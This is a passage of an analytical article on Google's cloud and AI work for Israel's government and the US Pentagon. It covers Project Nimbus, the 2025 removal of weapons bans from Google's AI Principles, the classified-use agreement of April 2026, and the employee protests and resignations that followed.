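The assessment described a planned "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would train with the government's security agencies and receive information from the government that they could not share with Google. Google's papers also mention a second contract, code-named Natrolite, for the classified work that Nimbus excludes. If Google has a part in Natrolite, its statement that Nimbus is not directed at classified work would be accurate but would reveal little about its overall work for Israel. Google did not respond when asked whether it was involved in Natrolite.

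Google can also learn about a customer's work when the customer asks for help. TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry*, published in April 2024, described a draft agreement under which Google would charge Israel's defense ministry more than $1 million for advice. The ministry already had its own "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google Cloud, and wanted to open it to "multiple units". The copy TIME saw was unsigned, but a Google employee had noted that the parties would sign offline. The draft did not specify what the units would do there. Google declined to comment on it, and the ministry did not respond.

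So Google could know that military units were joining its cloud, and help them join, without knowing what they would use it for. This makes its assurance hard to rely on, because a company that sees very little of its customers' work can describe what it meant to sell without being able to vouch for what they run.

### What the military is known to have done

In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that documents showed Google employees had sought more AI for Israel's military since the first weeks of the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. One employee in the cloud division had escalated the defence ministry's requests for more access to Vertex, a service for training and running AI models. The employee warned that the military might otherwise turn to Amazon, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*. In November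 2024 another employee asked for the military to have access to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The Jerusalem Post noted that the documents did not show how the military planned to use either product. Neither Google nor the military replied to requests for comment.

Israeli officials have spoken more openly about the cloud's value in the war, though not about the details. Gaby Portnoy, head of the National Cyber Directorate, said in 2024 that thanks to Nimbus "phenomenal things are happening during the fighting", but declined to elaborate. An officer in the army's computing unit credited the technology companies' cloud and AI services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. These remarks make it difficult to maintain that Nimbus is a civilian project, but they don't distinguish Google's contribution from Amazon's.

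The most specific allegation about Google appeared in February 2026, from a former employee who had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, that Google had broken its AI Principles in 2024. Google allegedly received a support request from an IDF email address, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of a Washington Post report. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complaint identified as a military contractor. The customer was using Gemini to analyse aerial footage and had found that it sometimes failed to identify drones, soldiers and other objects. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests before the problem apparently resolved itself.

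Google did not deny the exchange. It said its staff had answered "a general use question" as they would for anyone, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for "any meaningful usage". The spending suggests a trial rather than a large operation. But The Washington Post noted that Google's separate video analysis service costs 15 cents a minute after 1,000 free minutes, so $200 would cover about 22 hours of footage beyond the free allowance, enough to test a system. Gemini has its own prices, so this is only a rough guide.

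Low spending is also no evidence of the customer's purpose. Project Maven, which Google had called too close to weaponry, involved finding objects in aerial video. The customer here appears to have tried something similar with a product that Google sells to everyone, while the weapons ban was still in force. The complaint alleged that the footage came from operations in Gaza but gave no specific evidence, and no public evidence links the analysis to a strike.

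Two better-documented cases concern other companies' clouds:

| Supplier | Reported military use | What the supplier did or said |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Storing a large collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls | Cut off some of the military's access in September 2025 |
| Amazon | Uploading 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for facial recognition | Said it had no "visibility" into customers' workloads |

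Microsoft had separate contracts with Israel and could act once journalists exposed how its services were being used. The Guardian's November 2026 report concerns Amazon, the other Nimbus supplier. The IDF told The Jerusalem Post, for its article *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, that it does not comment on services related to operational needs. These cases show what a military can do with a commercial cloud, but they are not evidence of how the IDF used Google's.

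Reporters have also said that the Israeli military used Google Photos, a consumer service, to identify Palestinians in Gaza. The reports do not show that the military obtained it through Nimbus. Google would not say whether it allowed this use.

EFF, which had pressed Google about Nimbus since late 2024, acknowledged in April 2026 that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for every company. It called waiting for such proof "willful blindness" and asked Google to publish an independent human rights assessment. EFF wrote that Google had repeatedly promised to answer its questions but had taken no meaningful action. EFF is right that the lack of proof offers little reassurance, since the customer keeps its work secret and the supplier has limited means of checking. These are good reasons to investigate, but they don't prove that the Israeli military used Google's cloud to choose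 targets.

Much of what the public knows about Nimbus comes from leaks and from Google workers. In April 2024, staff opposed to the project held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed about 50 workers over the protests. In May 2026, an AI engineer in Britain brought a legal claim alleging that Google had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its work for Israel (Booth, 2026, *AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal over protests*).

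Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, resigned that October after failing to persuade executives to end the work. She then spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce such agreements against former workers who criticise it (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

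## Google Public Sector and the move to classified military work

On 28 June 2022, fourteen months after winning the Nimbus contract, Google set up Google Public Sector, a subsidiary to sell its cloud and AI services to American public bodies. In *Introducing Google Public Sector*, Kurian (2022) wrote that it would serve federal, state and local governments, schools and universities, and would have its own sales, engineering, support and compliance staff. The armed forces were already customers, and Kurian's examples of past work included the Air Force's pilot training and the Navy's rust detector.

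Google Public Sector also got its own board of directors, as the government arms of other technology companies have. Kurian described the board as a "feedback channel" for learning what customers needed and gave it no stated role in deciding which contracts were acceptable. On that subject he wrote only that the subsidiary would "operate in accordance with our existing principles". Those principles still contained the weapons ban in 2022, but Kurian did not say what would happen if Google changed them.

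At one of the subsidiary's later conferences in Washington, Kurian said Google was "committed to supporting the govt in all of its domains. Period." Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector* reports that he credited the subsidiary's independence with making this possible. In 2018 Google had promised to work with the military in many areas other than weapons. Kurian's statement made no exception for weapons, although it came from a sales speech rather than a policy, and "domains" is a vague word.

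### The 2025 rewriting of the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four bans from its AI Principles, including the one on weapons. In a letter to Pichai, Edward Markey and two other senators quoted the deleted text and asked whether Google was now developing anything that could be considered a weapon (Senator Markey's office, 2025). James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had written Google's blog post about the new principles, and the senators complained that it did not mention the deletion.

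In place of the bans, Google promised "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback, so that its AI would align with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also promised testing, monitoring and safeguards against harmful outcomes. These commitments describe how Google will work but do not identify any product it will refuse to make or any customer it will turn away.

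Manyika and Hassabis justified the new approach by pointing to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*). They also called for companies and governments to cooperate on AI for national security. Kent Walker made a similar argument in an April 2026 staff memo reported by the Financial Times. He wrote that "staying engaged with governments, including on national security" would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies (Techyes' *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*).

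This is a reasonable case for working with the military, but Google's 2018 principles already let it sell a defence ministry almost anything except AI for weapons and unlawful surveillance. Executives arguing from competition therefore also needed to explain why democracies would benefit from Google doing the excluded work, and they did not do so in their published reasons.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) reports that Hassabis later told DeepMind staff that nothing had changed about the principles. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the classified agreement described below, understood Google's test to be whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objected that nobody can break a principle of deciding each case when it arrives. Google had used almost the same test in 2018, but only for technologies likely to cause overall harm. It had excluded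 weapons regardless of their benefits, and it later dropped that exclusion.

It is less clear what became of the 2018 statement about continuing government and military work. The senators listed the four bans as deleted but did not mention the statement. Its survival would make little practical difference, because the five fields it named were only examples of work permitted alongside a ban. Veterans' healthcare was as acceptable after February 2025 as before, but once the bans were gone, nobody could use its presence on the list to argue that a targeting system was unacceptable.

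### The $200 million contract and GenAI.mil

Five months after the rewrite, Google Public Sector won a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, wrote that the Pentagon could use Google's AI chips, cloud infrastructure and software for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. He also noted that Google's "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks, were now approved for secret and top secret data. Google had now removed both obstacles it cited when it left the JEDI competition, by dropping the relevant principle and obtaining the security certifications.

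In its announcement, Google mentioned only addressing "defense challenges". The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages on this contract and similar ones with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The Pentagon also expected the work to refine the companies' models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

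Google agreed to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and run seminars on using AI responsibly.

The records do not show that Google itself built anything for an autonomous system, because the four companies' contracts share so much wording. The government also blacked out its descriptions of work added later, and Google did not answer The Intercept's questions. The stated aims still matter, because although Google can fairly say it does not know what a customer will do with a general cloud, this customer had put its purpose in writing and Google had agreed to help adapt the technology to it. By the factors Google published in 2018, this was a step from general-purpose tools towards custom work. A reviewer applying the weapons ban would have had to ask what each prototype was for.

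Gemini soon reached far more of the military through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal for commercial AI that opened in December 2025. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use the portal for sensitive but unclassified work. Gemini was its first product, and ChatGPT and Grok joined only on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

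In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the portal had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its launch. No published count supports his figure. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, attributes the growth partly to the arrival of Gemini and partly to clearer instructions to staff. The second explanation is more convincing because Gemini was there from the beginning. The article's examples of use are writing job descriptions and reports to Congress, which any version of Google's principles would have allowed.

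### The agreement for classified use

Google extended this business to classified work by amending its existing Pentagon contract. A person familiar with the matter said it was signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026 (Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026)). Google gave the Pentagon API access, which lets the department's own software send requests to Google's models and receive answers. Neither side has published the amendment, so what follows relies on passages quoted by reporters.

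The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The parties did agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and their choice of targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".

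That sentence is weaker than it first appears. "Should not" normally expresses advice, and The Next Web notes that the parties left "appropriate" oversight undefined. The oversight condition may also apply to both halves of the sentence, which would allow domestic mass surveillance if people supervised it properly. The sentence does not cover surveillance of foreigners.

The difference from 2018 is clearest in targeting. Suppose Gemini recommends a vehicle in drone footage as a target, and an officer checks the recommendation and orders a strike. This use would probably satisfy the 2026 wording because a human oversaw the decision. In 2018, Google judged Project Maven too close to weaponry, even though Maven did less than this.

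Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. These filters make a model refuse certain questions, such as how to build a bomb. The military has ordinary reasons to want them loosened, since a bomb disposal team needs to ask about explosives. But a filter is one of the few restrictions that work as well on a sealed network, where Google can't see how its models are used, as on the internet. Google therefore gave up control of a safeguard that could have made up for some of its inability to monitor use.

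Google probably sees very little of how its AI is used on classified networks. According to Reuters, these networks handle work that includes mission planning and weapons targeting. Managers at Google reassured staff that the deal was only for API access. Turner thought this misleading because it suggests that requests pass through Google's own data centres, where the company could check them. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the government's secure network and that nothing comes back. This fits Google's statement in May 2025 that customers could run Gemini on its isolated equipment at the secret and top secret levels, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes.

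When the deal became public, Google again named five fields in which it helps government agencies:

| | June 2018 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, search and rescue | Logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance, defence of critical infrastructure |
| Where Google named them | In its AI Principles | In a statement to reporters |
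| Accompanying limit on weapons | A ban on AI whose principal purpose is injury | A view that AI should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" |

Only cybersecurity is on both lists. Google was arguably more candid in the newer one, because it has a record of maintenance work for the Navy and Air Force and no publicly known search and rescue project. The newer list also includes work closer to combat, since military logistics includes moving ammunition. But Google could have supplied translation or maintenance software under a contract limited to those uses, so the fields it named do not explain why the Pentagon needed permission for every lawful purpose.

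### Google's case and the lawyers' reading

A Google spokesperson said that offering its commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security" and described Google as part of a "broad consortium" of suppliers. DW reported that the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others on 1 May, so Google was right that its position was common.

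Google also had reason to fear refusing. Anthropic had insisted on binding limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" and barred its products. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, but Google could not have counted on that in April. Anthropic's refusal also did not keep AI off classified networks. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move the classified work still using Anthropic's products to other suppliers within weeks, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

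Google's past made it even harder to bargain for a veto, because the company was trying to overcome a reputation for abandoning military work. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and feared it might "bow out again".

These pressures help explain why Google accepted terms that appear weaker than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance and that Google's did not. He also read Google's contract as requiring it to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence,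 judged Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* contrasts Google's duty to adjust its filters with OpenAI's control over its own safety systems.

The comparison is tentative because OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and, as Bullock pointed out, other clauses could undermine its guarantees. The reading of Google's own terms is more certain, since a court could hardly treat "should not be used for" as a strict prohibition when the same agreement denies Google any say over lawful operations.

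Before the signing, Turner had proposed a different arrangement in a 25-page draft. It combined contractual limits on use with an internal body of seven reviewers, two of them from Google Cloud. The reviewers could delay a deal by up to ten days. Executives could overrule them, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose each time they did. Hassabis referred Turner to two senior policy employees for an assessment, but he never received one. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He thinks Google should then have refused the deal, and that showing independence early might have helped it take a joint position with OpenAI and Anthropic.

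### Letters and resignations

On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees published a letter urging Pichai to reject all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Over 20 of the employees were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that they also asked Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts and create a permanent ethics board that includes employees.

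A ban on classified work is easier for Google to apply than a rule about fields of work, because Google knows at the point of sale whether a network is classified, even when it cannot know what people do there. But the ban would also block harmless work, such as defending a secret network against hackers, which the 2018 statement had welcomed. Turner thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place, but he signed it because he preferred that line to none.

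The letter later gathered about a thousand signatures, far fewer than the 2018 petition against Maven, and Google kept the contract. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used for organising. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never announced it internally.

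René Mayrhofer, a senior figure in Android security who had been at Google since 2017, resigned in June, writing that the company had lost its moral compass. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he objected to Google's growing military ties and its retreat from environmental commitments. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signatory of a 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, had also left by early August, but no public information connects his departure to the agreement.

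In October the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned, telling the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who also opposed Nimbus, left the same month. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She had started out working on AI to route power through electricity grids. In her resignation letter she wrote that AI might do such things in a "fantasy world", but not the general-purpose AI that companies were racing to develop.

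Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable use policies and AI Principles. It may well do so, but since February 2025 the principles have included no ban that would rule out a weapons contract. The named resignations are too few to show what most Google staff think, and the BBC gave no total for the others it said had left or were preparing to leave.

### The drone-swarm withdrawal

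The one substantial piece of evidence that Google still turns down some weapons work is its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest. The contest sought technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones with spoken commands such as "left". Google had advanced in the contest, but on 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web reports that records seen by Bloomberg show the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal became public only on 28 April, alongside the news of the classified agreement.

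If the review was decisive, Google gave up a chance at the prize to avoid work that its published principles no longer ruled out. That would suggest Google still had concerns about weapons after it rewrote those principles in 2025. Turner, who otherwise criticizes the company harshly, accepts that the review constrains at least some projects.

The contest was also an easy case to recognise because its organisers had described the product and its use in advance. Under the classified agreement, Google approved access once, and the Pentagon chooses the uses afterwards. A unit could ask Gemini to help write software for controlling drones without the reviewers seeing a new proposal. Google has not published the review's reasoning, and its official explanation is still a lack of resources, so it could enter a similar contest next year without contradicting its public statements.
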